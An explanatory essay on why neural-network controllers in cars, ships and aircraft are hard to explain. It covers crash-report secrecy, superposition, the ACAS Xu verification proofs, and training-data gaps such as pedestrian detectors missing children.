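# Opacity and explanation in neural-network controllers for safety-critical vehicles

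## What a learned vehicle controller is and what makes one opaque

A vehicle controller is the software that turns sensor data into a vehicle's movements, such as steering and braking in a car, rudder and engine orders on a ship, or thrust and control surfaces in an aircraft. Engineers long wrote this software as explicit rules and equations, so a patient reader of the source code could trace a movement back to the line that commanded it. Much of the work is now done by neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers set by a training procedure. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) calls such methods the predominant approach to the problems of automated driving. It contrasts them with older, symbolic AI, which worked through statements a person could follow, whereas a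 network transforms its input through learned parameters too numerous and abstract to read.

### One braking decision

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and a cyclist 30 metres ahead is riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second. A parked van blocks the cyclist's side of the road. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) divide the driving task into perception, localisation, planning and control. Many engineers add prediction as a stage between perception and planning.

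Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) into a list of objects, such as a cyclist 30 metres ahead moving at 5 metres per second and a stationary van. Localisation determines the car's position, typically with satellite navigation. Prediction estimates where each object will be over the next few seconds. It might assign a 70% chance to the cyclist swinging out around the van and a 30% chance to the cyclist stopping behind it.

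The planner then chooses the trajectory the car will follow. The gap is closing at 9 metres per second. To match the cyclist's speed with 10 metres to spare, the car has to lose those 9 metres per second while the gap shrinks by 20 metres, which takes a steady deceleration of 9² / (2 × 20), or about 2 metres per second squared. That is ordinary braking, well short of an emergency stop. Control, the last stage, converts the chosen trajectory into brake pressure and steering angle, measures what the car actually does and corrects the difference many times a second. (The word "control" covers only this stage; "controller" means the whole chain.)

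If the car brakes late, an engineer can look for the stage that failed. The object list may have omitted the cyclist, or the list may have been right and the prediction wrong.

### Weights, layers and activations

That kind of search gets harder once networks fill the stages. A network consists of simple units in layers. The first layer receives the input, for instance the brightness of every pixel in a camera image, each later layer receives the outputs of earlier ones, and the last delivers a result such as an object label or a trajectory. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed function. One common choice of function replaces negative sums with zero:

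activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

The activation is the number the unit outputs for a given input. With inputs of 0.8 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.4, the sum is 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.4, so the activation is 0.7. If the second input rises to 1.5, the sum drops to −0.3 and the activation is zero. The activations change with every camera frame, while the weights usually stay the same until someone installs new software.

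Developers set the weights in two main ways. In imitation learning, the training data pair sensor recordings with the trajectories that human drivers followed. The network produces its own trajectory for each recording, and a formula called the loss measures the error, for example as the average squared distance between the two trajectories. Calculus gives, for every weight, the direction in which a small change would reduce the loss, and the training program moves each weight a little that way:

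w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η is a small step size. If the human drivers slowed behind cyclists, the weights gradually move, over many repetitions, towards values that produce slowing in similar scenes. The recordings include the drivers' braking but rarely their reasons for it.

Reinforcement learning trains the network with a score instead of human examples. The network drives, usually in a simulator, while a reward function adds points for progress and subtracts them for collisions or harsh braking. Training makes the actions that lead to a higher total more probable. The total is usually r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one time step and γ is a number slightly below 1, so that distant rewards count for less. Engineers write the reward function, but the manoeuvres that earn the reward come from trial and error. Some developers start with imitation and refine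 the result with reinforcement learning. None of these approaches requires engineers to write rules for particular situations, such as encountering a cyclist.

### Three ways to divide the work

A modular controller is divided into stages that engineers build and test separately. Some stages, almost always including perception, use a neural network, and others use hand-written code. The stages exchange quantities that a person can read. In the braking example, an engineer can find in the log the cyclist's position and speed as perception passed them on. The network inside the perception module is as hard to read as any other, but its mistakes appear at a known point, the module's output. The drawback is that the planner receives only the information that the object list has fields for. A cyclist's glance over the shoulder is a good sign of a coming swerve, but the list may well have no field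 for it.

An end-to-end model is one network trained as a whole to map sensor data to a trajectory or control command. It need not form an object list. Information about the cyclist, possibly including the glance, passes through the layers as activations to which no engineer assigned a meaning. Developers often add outputs that draw the detected objects and lanes. These drawings look much like the object list of a modular system, but the network may compute the boxes and the trajectory from partly different activations. A correct box around the cyclist therefore does not establish that the box played any part in the braking.

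A vision-language-action model takes in images, writes text about the scene and outputs a trajectory. If the scene includes a cyclist, the text might read, "Cyclist moving out to pass a parked van; slow down." Any passenger could understand that, but the text may not influence the trajectory. Whether it does varies between models and has to be tested by experiment.

Manufacturers can also combine designs. A car with a neural-network planner may have a separate emergency braking system that follows simple rules, so either piece of software can stop the car.

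### Opaque to whom

A controller is opaque to someone who cannot work out why it acted as it did or what it will do next. The same car may therefore be opaque to its owner and fairly clear to the people who built it.

The engineer who trained the network has the weights, the activations and the sensor logs, and can replay the cyclist scene with one thing changed, but lacks a way to translate all those numbers into reasons. A supervisor (a safety driver, remote operator, ship's officer or pilot) may have only seconds to take in an explanation, and mostly needs to know what will happen next. An accident investigator has more time, but may lack the recordings, the exact software version or the manufacturer's cooperation. An explanation method that helps one of these people may therefore be useless to another. Kuznietsov and colleagues draw similar distinctions: developers need insight into a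 model to debug it, regulators need it to audit and certify, and users need explanations that help them trust the car only as far as its abilities justify.

Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016), an article about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, distinguishes three causes of opacity. A company or state may keep a system secret, or the person looking at it may lack the technical skill to understand it. The opacity may also come from the character of machine-learning algorithms and the scale at which they run, in which case neither disclosure nor training in computer science is enough to remove it.

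Unlike a spam filter, a vehicle controller shares the road with other people. *A Laboratory on the Road* (Eriksson, 2026), an article on European type approval, extends Burrell's list to cover behaviour that emerges from interaction in open, physical environments. For example, a cyclist may hesitate because the car slows, and the car may slow further because the cyclist hesitates. An engineer who inspected only the software would not find this standoff, and a laboratory test would reproduce it only if its designers thought to include a hesitant cyclist.

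### Secrecy in Tesla's crash reports

Secrecy is the easiest of these causes to document, and Tesla is the best-documented case. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires manufacturers to report certain crashes in which automation was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. It distinguishes Level 2 driver assistance from automated driving systems (Levels 3 to 5). Level 2 systems steer and control speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged. Automated driving systems perform the entire driving task, most of them only under certain conditions. Tesla's Autopilot and "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" are Level 2.

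*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, a running investigation by the electric-vehicle news site Electrek, counted nearly 4,000 Tesla reports of Level 2 crashes as of October 2026, roughly 85% of the industry's total. The count is a poor measure of danger because, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency does not adjust the figures for distance driven, and a manufacturer whose cars automatically transmit data learns of more crashes than one that relies on customer complaints. Tesla's reports stand out for how little they contain. According to Electrek, the company withholds three fields on virtually all of them: the written narrative, the software version, and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (the conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system). Tesla withholds the narrative on 99.9% of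 its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold essentially no narratives.

The percentages are Electrek's own, but NHTSA's documents confirm the mechanism. Under the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), companies may claim confidentiality for exactly those three fields, and NHTSA instructs them that requests "should be narrowly tailored". Claims on nearly every report are hard to reconcile with that instruction. According to NHTSA's guide to the data files, *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, the redaction label means that a company has made a claim, on which the agency may not have ruled. (Contrary to Electrek's account, since June 2025 a tow-away alone makes a crash reportable under the order only if the car has an automated driving system.) While a claim stands, NHTSA officials can read the withheld text but cannot publish it, so journalists and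 bereaved families cannot see it.

On the evening of 6 October 2025, a lorry hit a 2020 Tesla Model 3 that was standing still in a live lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol did not know why the car had stopped. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* matched the crash, by place, time and vehicle, to a filing in which Tesla gave the driver-assistance status as "Verified Engaged" and the speed as 0 mph, with the usual three fields blacked out. Electrek suggests that the software may have braked for an obstacle that was not there, or that the driver may have fallen ill while the system held the car. With those fields blacked out, nobody can tell from the public file which explanation is right.

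Investigators did get an answer in another fatal crash, in which a Model 3 ran into a family's house in Texas. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, found that the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. If the driver had not touched the pedal, the investigators would have needed to know why the software commanded the speed it did, and they could not have learned that from a record of pedal positions.

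Besides crash narratives, the public cannot read some safety reviews and company replies to regulators. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that the Dutch vehicle regulator, which approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request. EU member states may vote on the same system, which Tesla now calls Tesla Assisted Driving, as early as 15 December, according to the European Transport Safety Council's *Q&A* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA put 21 questions to Tesla about its new Cybercab, and the public version of the reply contains no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026). NHTSA itself has had to wait for some facts, and in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) it opened an inquiry into Tesla crash reports that arrived several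 months or more after the crashes.

Tesla has lifted the secrecy around its robotaxi crash narratives, but the opacity of machine learning remains. By mid-May 2026 it had released the narratives of all 17 reported crashes of its robotaxis in Austin, which Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* sets out one by one. In several, another road user ran into a stationary Tesla, which is favourable to the company and which outsiders could not have known before. In another, from September 2025, the robotaxi turned left into a parking lot entrance and hit a metal chain at 6 mph. The published account does not give the cause. Perception may have missed the chain, or detected it and passed it to a planner that gave it too little weight, and an engineer with the full logs might still need experiments to tell which.

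Eriksson's addition applies to a third Austin crash. A robotaxi waiting to merge from a turning lane crept forward at up to 2 mph while still giving way, and an SUV hit it from behind. The SUV driver may have thought the robotaxi was pulling out. If so, the cause was how the two road users interpreted each other, and a complete account of the network's activations would cover only the robotaxi's side.

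### Showing what and showing why

The account of the metal chain describes an event without giving a reason for it, and researchers do not always distinguish between the two. Atakishiyev and colleagues use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably, and Kuznietsov and colleagues call a car transparent when the people involved can understand its decisions. Narrower definitions avoid some confusion. Transparency means showing what the system perceives and does, for example by displaying boxes around detected objects, the planned path, or a message that the car is braking. Explainability means showing why the system does what it does. A display can be completely accurate without telling a safety driver why the car has just changed lanes.

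An explanation is faithful if it identifies what produced the decision and plausible if it sounds right to a person, and it can be either without the other. For example, a car may have braked because of a shadow on the road, even though that sounds like an error in the explanation, while the more convincing explanation that a child was near the kerb may be wrong. People can judge plausibility by reading the explanation. To judge faithfulness, they have to change one thing in the input, the network or its text, hold the rest fixed and see whether the decision changes.

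In a case modelled on a real test with a cyclist, a car approaches the cyclist and stops in time, and the display reads "cyclist". The planner would have driven on, but a separate emergency brake stopped the car.

The display is fine as transparency, since the perception software had detected a cyclist, but as an explanation of the stop it is plausible and unfaithful. The cyclist did cause the stop, in the sense that the emergency brake would not have fired on an empty road. However, the word on the screen is false as a report on the planner, and most viewers will read it that way because they have no reason to suspect that a second system was involved.

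Deleting the cyclist from a replay of the approach cannot show which system stopped the car. The car will drive on whether the planner or the emergency brake did the braking, so this result does not confirm that the display was right. To find out, the engineer has to leave the cyclist in place and switch off the emergency brake. If the simulated car then fails to stop, the planner was not responsible for the stop. If it still stops, the planner was braking too, either system would have been enough, and a faithful explanation has to mention both.

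A safety driver who trusts the display will expect the planner to slow down for the next cyclist too, and may wait too long to brake in a situation that the emergency system does not cover.

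## Why the parameters of a network do not explain its decisions

If a manufacturer published every weight and bias in its controller, an engineer with the sensor log of a drive could recompute the car's trajectory exactly. But this would only repeat the arithmetic the car's computer performed, and the engineer would still not know why the car braked. To explain the braking, the engineer has to know what the numbers represent, and training does not guarantee that any single weight or unit represents something a person could name. This is true even of networks that are tiny by current standards.

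### Three controllers and their sizes

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. When another aircraft comes near, it recommends a weak turn to the left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, a strong turn at 3 degrees per second, or "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed. Its designers first computed a table that scores each of these five recommendations in each of 120 million situations. The table's 600 million numbers took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, therefore trained neural networks to approximate the table in about a thousandth of the space.

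The prototype that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, examined divides the work among 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous recommendation and the time left until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Each network has five inputs (the distance to the intruder, two angles and two speeds), five outputs, and between them six hidden layers of 50 units. The first hidden layer has 5 × 50 weights and 50 biases, or 300 parameters. Each of the other five has 50 × 50 + 50 = 2,550, and the output layer has 50 × 5 + 5 = 255. That makes 13,305 parameters per network and 598,725 for all 45. (Julian and colleagues describe a slightly smaller version, with 45 units per layer and about 11,000 parameters per network.)

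PilotNet, which NVIDIA built in 2015 and 2016, steered a car using images from one front-facing camera. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes a network with nine layers, about 250,000 parameters and 27 million connections. It has far more connections than parameters because five of the layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the image and reuse each filter's weights at every position. A filter in the first convolutional layer covers 5 × 5 pixels in three colour channels, so it needs only 75 weights for the whole image. The designers intended the three fully connected layers after the convolutional ones to do the steering, but because they trained the whole network together, they could not cleanly separate the layers that extract features from the layers that steer.

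Current driving models are far larger. The model card for NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), a vision-language-action model, lists 8.2 billion parameters in the part that processes images and text and 2.3 billion in the part that generates the trajectory. The total of 10.5 billion is about 17,500 times the total for the ACAS Xu networks. In August 2026 NVIDIA released the weights of a successor with 34 billion parameters, Alpamayo 2 Super, partly as a teacher for smaller models that run in the car.

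Anyone can download the weights of both Alpamayo models, so secrecy is no obstacle to studying them.

### Weights without a fixed effect

In the earlier example of a unit with weights of 2 and −1, raising the first weight to 2.1 increases the activation from 0.7 to 0.78 when the second input is 0.5. When the second input is 1.5, the same change has no effect, because the sum is still negative and the activation stays at zero. The weight's effect on the activation therefore depends on the unit's inputs, which after the first layer are the outputs of other units. Its effect on the final decision also depends on every weight between this unit and the output.

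Katz and colleagues give a small example with one input, two hidden units and one output. The first hidden unit receives the input multiplied by 1, the second receives it multiplied by −1, and both replace negative values with 0. The output is the first activation minus the second. An input of 3 produces activations of 3 and 0, so the output is 3. An input of −3 produces 0 and 3, so the output is −3. The network copies its input, but a reader cannot tell this from any one of its four weights and has to work through both cases to find out.

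An ACAS Xu network has 300 such units, each of which either passes on its sum or outputs zero. For any one pattern of active and inactive units, the network reduces to a linear formula in its five inputs, and an engineer can calculate the formula that applied in a given encounter. That formula stops applying as soon as a change in distance or angle switches one unit on or off. In principle there are 2³⁰⁰ patterns, roughly 2 followed by 90 zeros. Many can never occur, but the list of formulas would still be far too long to serve as an explanation.

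### Information spread over many units

Julian and colleagues found evidence that particular weights do not handle particular kinds of encounter. If they did, an engineer could at least divide the network into regions and study them separately. The evidence came from an attempt to make a single large ACAS Xu network of about 600,000 parameters run faster. They removed the connections with the smallest weights, 2% at a time, and retrained the network after each cut. They could remove up to 40% of the connections with only minor changes in the recommendations. At 60%, both the error in the scores and the share of situations in which the network departed from the table had doubled.

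The new mistakes did not cluster in a few types of encounter. Julian and colleagues describe the changes as "sporadic and global", and they had expected this, since a changed weight in an early layer can affect every value computed after it. (The retraining also altered the surviving weights, so the experiment does not reveal what any one removed connection had contributed.)

A second result from the same work supports the same conclusion. The original table penalized "clear of conflict" in a sharply bounded band of situations, and the networks fitted the edges of the band badly. When the developers removed the penalty from the training data and applied it afterwards in ordinary code, the network's scores improved across the whole table, including at close range. Fitting the abrupt jump in one set of situations had been using up weights that also served the others.

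In a car's neural network, the information that a cyclist is about to swerve may consist of small differences in hundreds of activations, which researchers call a distributed representation. None of these activations would stand out to an engineer reading a log.

### Units that respond to unrelated things

Some units in a neural network respond to one kind of thing, such as the units in image-recognition networks that reliably detect curves. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes activations harder to read. Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, call this a key obstacle to understanding a network's internal activations. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, also assume that single units encode several unrelated features. Both papers study driving models,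 but for this point they rely on earlier research into other kinds of network.

A common remedy is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate the mixed features. The separation can be incomplete. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) applied one to a network that identifies aircraft types in photographs and does not control a vehicle. One of the recovered features responded mainly to the rear landing gear of Boeing 737s, but also to the area around their engines.

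A unit can be polysemantic even when the network has enough units to give each feature its own. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) describes two features stored in two units. If a pedestrian produces the activations (1, 0) and a cyclist produces (0, 1), each unit has one meaning. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, the pedestrian produces (0.71, 0.71) and the cyclist produces (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit's activation is now 0.71 for either of them, although the two units together still distinguish them perfectly.

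According to the survey *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), mathematicians have shown that random initial weights can also leave some units polysemantic, even when there are more units than features.

### Superposition

In superposition, a network stores more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and must record whether a pedestrian, a cyclist or a traffic cone is present. The units output their sums unchanged, so their values can be negative. Each object gets a direction, and the three directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0) for the pedestrian, (−0.5, 0.87) for the cyclist and (−0.5, −0.87) for the cone. If several objects are present, the layer's output is the sum of their directions.

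The first unit's value is −0.5 for both a cyclist and a cone, so an engineer who watches only that unit cannot tell the two apart. The engineer would also be wrong to label the unit a "pedestrian detector" merely because its value is 1 for a pedestrian.

The next layer can do better because it receives both values. To look for a cyclist, it multiplies the two values by −0.5 and 0.87, adds the products and replaces a negative result with zero. It looks for the other two objects in the same way, using their directions:

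| Objects present | First unit | Second unit | Pedestrian readout | Cyclist readout | Cone readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cyclist | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cone | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cyclist and cone | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With one object present, the readouts are correct. With a cyclist and a cone, both readouts drop to one half, so a planner that brakes only for a cyclist readout above 0.6 would not brake. With all three objects, the directions cancel and the layer's output is the same as for an empty road. Shi and colleagues point out that in this arrangement the information is lost, so no later processing can recover it.

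Training can nevertheless favour sharing units between objects. Suppose a network has two units to represent pedestrians, cyclists and cones, and each appears in 5% of camera frames, independently of the others. If the network reserves one unit for pedestrians and one for cyclists, and ignores cones, its average squared error is 0.05 per frame. If all three share the two units, the network makes errors only when two or three of them appear together, and its average squared error is about 0.004. Sharing gives a lower error as long as each object appears in fewer than about 46% of frames.

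Real objects do not appear independently. Roadworks bring cones, pedestrians and swerving cyclists together, and this code fails in those frames. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that rare features are natural candidates for sharing, while safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. A feature can easily be both rare and safety-critical, and training on a loss averaged over all frames does not reserve a unit for it.

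Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that training does produce such codes. They gave small networks two units to store five features of differing importance. When all the features were usually present, the networks stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent from 80% of the examples, the networks stored four, as two pairs with opposite directions. When each was absent from 90%, they stored all five, with directions arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

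It is uncertain how far this carries over to a driving model. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Overlap would also be less of a problem in wide layers than in the two-unit example, because a space with hundreds of dimensions has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular directions.

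An engineer who found the direction in a real network's activations that represents the cyclist would still have only part of an explanation, because the network may store that information without using it in the braking decision. To check whether the network uses it, the engineer would have to alter the activations along that direction and see whether the trajectory changes.

### What the proofs about ACAS Xu establish

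There is one kind of certainty that full access to the weights can provide. Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, proves statements about a network's inputs and outputs, for example that it never recommends "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead. The program searches for a counterexample, meaning an input in the specified range for which the statement is false. It treats the network as a system of equations, and where it cannot otherwise determine whether a unit is active, it tries both possibilities. If every branch ends in a contradiction, the statement holds for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range, which no number of test flights could show. (For speed the program uses rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues do not claim a strict guarantee.)

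Reluplex showed that two statements about intruders directly ahead held in all 42 networks to which they applied. Another, which limits the score for "clear of conflict" when the intruder is distant and much slower, held in 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on four others. A statement about encounters with a large vertical separation was false. It said that after a "weak left", the network would either continue with it or advise "clear of conflict", but Reluplex found an input for which it did neither. The developers had that input and all 13,305 parameters, but there was no faulty line to correct, so they planned to retrain the network.

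A proof establishes what a controller will do within the specified range, but it does not explain why. For one network, Reluplex proved that the recommendation is always "strong right" when a nearby intruder approaches from the left. The proof took 58,914 case distinctions about which units are active. A person who read them all would learn that no other output is possible, but not what in the encounter made a strong turn score better than a weak one.

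The proofs also cover only one recommendation at a time, whereas a flight is a sequence of them. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, under the generous assumptions of perfect sensors, instant turns and an intruder that flies straight. Their program usually took no more than a minute to find encounters that ended in a near mid-air collision. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turned it back.

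In another encounter, the recommendation switched from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before the collision. At that moment, the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which is the same direction, but the number the network receives jumped by 360. Bak and Tran had every weight and an exact replay, yet they could only call the jump a "strong candidate root cause". To confirm it, they would have needed to remove the jump while leaving the rest of the encounter unchanged.

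### What size contributes

A system with more numbers is not necessarily harder to understand, although people often blame the opacity of driving models on their billions of parameters. The ACAS Xu table has 600 million entries, each the score of one recommendation in one situation, so anyone can look up an encounter and compare five scores. The table does not give the reasoning behind a score, but it is clear what each score refers to. The networks that replaced the table have a thousandth as many numbers, and hardly any of them mean anything on their own.

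A patient reader can understand a sufficiently small network from its weights, for example one with four, but 13,305 weights are already far too many. The limit therefore lies well below the size of any controller discussed here, and networks with thousands of parameters exceed it, not just those with billions.

PilotNet has fewer than half as many parameters as the ACAS Xu networks, yet it is harder to prove anything useful about it. A few inequalities about distance and angle define "intruder directly ahead" for ACAS Xu, but nobody can write down the set of all pixel values that show PilotNet a cyclist ahead. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the proof method to convolutional networks like PilotNet, but it does not define that set.

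It is also unclear whether larger networks mix more meanings in each unit. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a large enough network might give every feature its own unit. But in their experiments with far more features than units, doubling the number of units also doubled the number of stored features, so the number of features per unit stayed the same. Driving models could follow either pattern.

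Finally, readable parameters do not guarantee an understandable decision. A ship planner with seven readable cost terms can still puzzle a navigator who does not see how the rejected manoeuvres scored.

Larger networks do take more work to analyse. The proofs about distant intruders took about 110 hours of computing for 41 small networks, and in the worst case the number of cases doubles with every added unit. Bak and Tran avoid this by rounding the inputs to a grid and running the network at each relevant grid point, which works for a network of any size as long as it has few inputs. Alpamayo-1.5 receives 16 images of 320 × 576 pixels at a time, or almost 9 million colour values, which is far too many for a grid. A larger model can also distinguish more situations, so an engineer has more features to find and name. Whether a single weight means anything to a person depends much less on the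 network's size than on training, which adjusts the weights only to improve the output.

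## How gaps in the training data hide what a controller has learned

Training adjusts a network's weights to improve its output on recorded scenes and does not directly constrain what it does in other scenes. Two networks can therefore produce the same output on every recorded scene but different outputs on a new one. Their scores on recorded test scenes will be the same, so an engineer who has only the scores cannot tell which rule either network learned.

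### Several rules with the same score

Suppose the drivers in a set of recordings braked whenever there was a cyclist ahead, and every one of those cyclists happened to be passing a parked van. Four rules fit the recordings perfectly:

| Scene | In the recordings? | Brake for cyclists | Brake for vans | Brake only for both together | Brake for either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and van | Yes, driver brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes | Brakes |
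| Neither | Yes, driver continues | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Cyclist, no van | No | Brakes | Continues | Continues | Brakes |
| Van, no cyclist | No | Continues | Brakes | Continues | Brakes |

Two of these rules would keep the car moving towards a cyclist on an otherwise empty street. Every unrecorded scene doubles the number of rules that fit. Ten yes-or-no features make 1,024 possible scenes, and recordings of 1,000 of them still leave 2²⁴, or about 17 million, rules with a perfect score. (Networks reach some rules more easily than others, so the rules are not equally likely, but the score gives no clue to which one training arrived at.)

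Unreliability and opacity are separate problems, and a controller can have either without the other. A hand-written rule that ignores every object shorter than 30 cm is unreliable around low obstacles, yet anyone who reads it can predict the failure. A network that happened to learn "brake for cyclists" would never fail in the example, but its engineer would have no more grounds for trusting it than a network that had learned "brake for vans". An engineer might still object that gaps in the data are a reliability problem, which more data would solve, and have little to do with opacity. The objection is partly right, because if engineers could read the rule from the weights, incomplete data would cause errors but no opacity. Since they cannot, they have to infer the rule from the network's behaviour, and the recordings show them only part of that behaviour.

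### Rare scenes

Most driving is uneventful, so an average over ordinary driving gives little weight to difficult manoeuvres. Many researchers test planners on nuScenes, a set of recorded city drives. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) found in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* that the car is driving straight ahead in 73.9% of the nuScenes data.

The same study also compared two versions of a simple camera-based planner, one of which had also been trained to recognise map features such as road boundaries. In turns, the version without the map training had a collision rate of 2.25%, against 0.78% for the version with it. On straight stretches its rate was lower, at 0.40% against 0.91%. Turns make up only about 13% of the test scenes, so the overall average also favoured the version without the map training, at 0.59% against 0.89%. A developer who went by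 the average would have chosen the planner that collides almost three times as often in turns.

Some scenes are too rare to affect an average. The crash in which a Tesla robotaxi hit a metal chain in Austin in September 2025 may have involved such a scene, although its cause has not been published. To find out whether a gap in the training data was to blame, Tesla's engineers could replay the approach with a solid gate in place of the chain. But if the car stopped, that might be because gates are common in the data or because they are bigger than chains. A better test would be to retrain the network with added recordings of chains and change nothing else.

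### Under-represented people

Pedestrian detectors miss some groups more often than others. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran eight detectors on 8,311 street images, after labelling the people in them by apparent age and gender and, in one collection, by skin tone. On average the detectors missed 43.89% of children and 23.75% of adults, rising to 63.20% and 37.72% at night. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) had already reported clearly worse performance on children.

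An overall score hides this difference because only 591 of the 20,115 people with an age label, or about 3%, are children. Cascade R-CNN, one of the most accurate detectors in the test, missed 5.12% of adults and 26.57% of children, or 5.75% overall. If it had missed every child, the overall figure would have risen only to 7.9%.

A shortage of children in the training data may not fully explain why the detectors missed them. Children also take up less of the image, and the people the detectors missed tended to be small in the image. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare children with adults who appear equally tall, or retrain a detector with more children and change nothing else.

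The evidence on skin tone has changed since the first reports. In 2023, Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* reported that detectors were 7.52% better at finding light-skinned people, based on the first version of the same study. In the revised version, the average gap is 0.44 percentage points, and three of the four general-purpose detectors missed light-skinned people significantly more often, by 2 to 4 points.

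A more accurate detector can have a larger age gap. The four general-purpose detectors missed the fewest people of any age, but their miss rates for children and adults differed by 21 to 30 percentage points, compared with 13 to 17 for the four specialised pedestrian detectors.

Two tests of more recent detectors do not cover age, so they do not show whether the gap for children has narrowed. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), YOLO11 detected about 82% to 83% of people on average across groups defined by gender, ethnicity and skin tone, but the test did not use driving images. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on street images with 194,909 pedestrians sorted by pose. The detectors more often missed people seen from the side, people with parallel legs and people with straight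 arms. The side view matters most for safety because it usually shows someone crossing the road. Cascade R-CNN had the smallest bias of the eight, smaller than that of any YOLOv12 version.

The result for arms suggests that a lack of examples does not explain every such gap. About three quarters of the pedestrians in that test had straight arms, yet the detectors missed them more often than those with bent arms.

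These are all research detectors. Jie Zhang, who worked on the age study, points out in King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker skinned pedestrians say scientists* that manufacturers do not release the details of their own. Zhang expects the same biases in them because manufacturers usually build on the same open-source systems. This is a reasonable guess, but confirming it would require measuring those detectors. The figures also do not cover ships or trains. For a ship's detector, the comparable question might be whether it misses kayaks and small fishing boats more often than merchant ships, and answering it would require images taken at sea.

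Adding recordings of an underrepresented group will not help if the drivers in them treated that group worse. Human drivers show racial and gender bias when yielding to pedestrians, and *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) reports that language models acting as drivers can inherit this bias.

### Causes missing from the log

The recordings may also lack something that the expert knew. Suppose a ship's officer who wants to overtake a slower vessel agrees by radio which side to pass on. The log contains the radar picture and the ship's course but no radio traffic. In half of the recordings the ship turns 10 degrees to the left, and in the other half 10 degrees to the right, with nothing in the log to distinguish them. If the network outputs a turn of x degrees, its average squared error is

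½(x − 10)² + ½(x + 10)² = x² + 100

which is smallest when x is zero. The network therefore learns to hold its course towards the other ship's stern, which no officer in the recordings ever did. An engineer who looked for the reason in the radar input would not find it, because the radio call that determined each turn was never among the inputs.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025) point out in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* that one generally cannot recover the expert's rule from such records without further assumptions. Their method uses the history of each trajectory, which can reveal part of the missing information. For instance, a ship that has already edged to the left has probably agreed to pass on that side. The method also assumes that random disturbances such as wind stop mattering after a known number of time steps.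 They tested it in simulated control tasks, none of which involved a ship.

Sometimes the developers leave out an input. For example, the planner described in the section on named concepts had no features for cyclists.

### Mistakes the expert never made

Good drivers stay in their lane, so recordings of them rarely show how to get back into it. A car travelling at 14 metres per second with its heading off by one degree drifts sideways by about 24 cm every second. After five seconds it is more than a metre from where the recorded drivers would have been, and both the camera view and the right response may be missing from the data. The network's small errors can thus carry the car into scenes where nobody knows what rule the network will follow.

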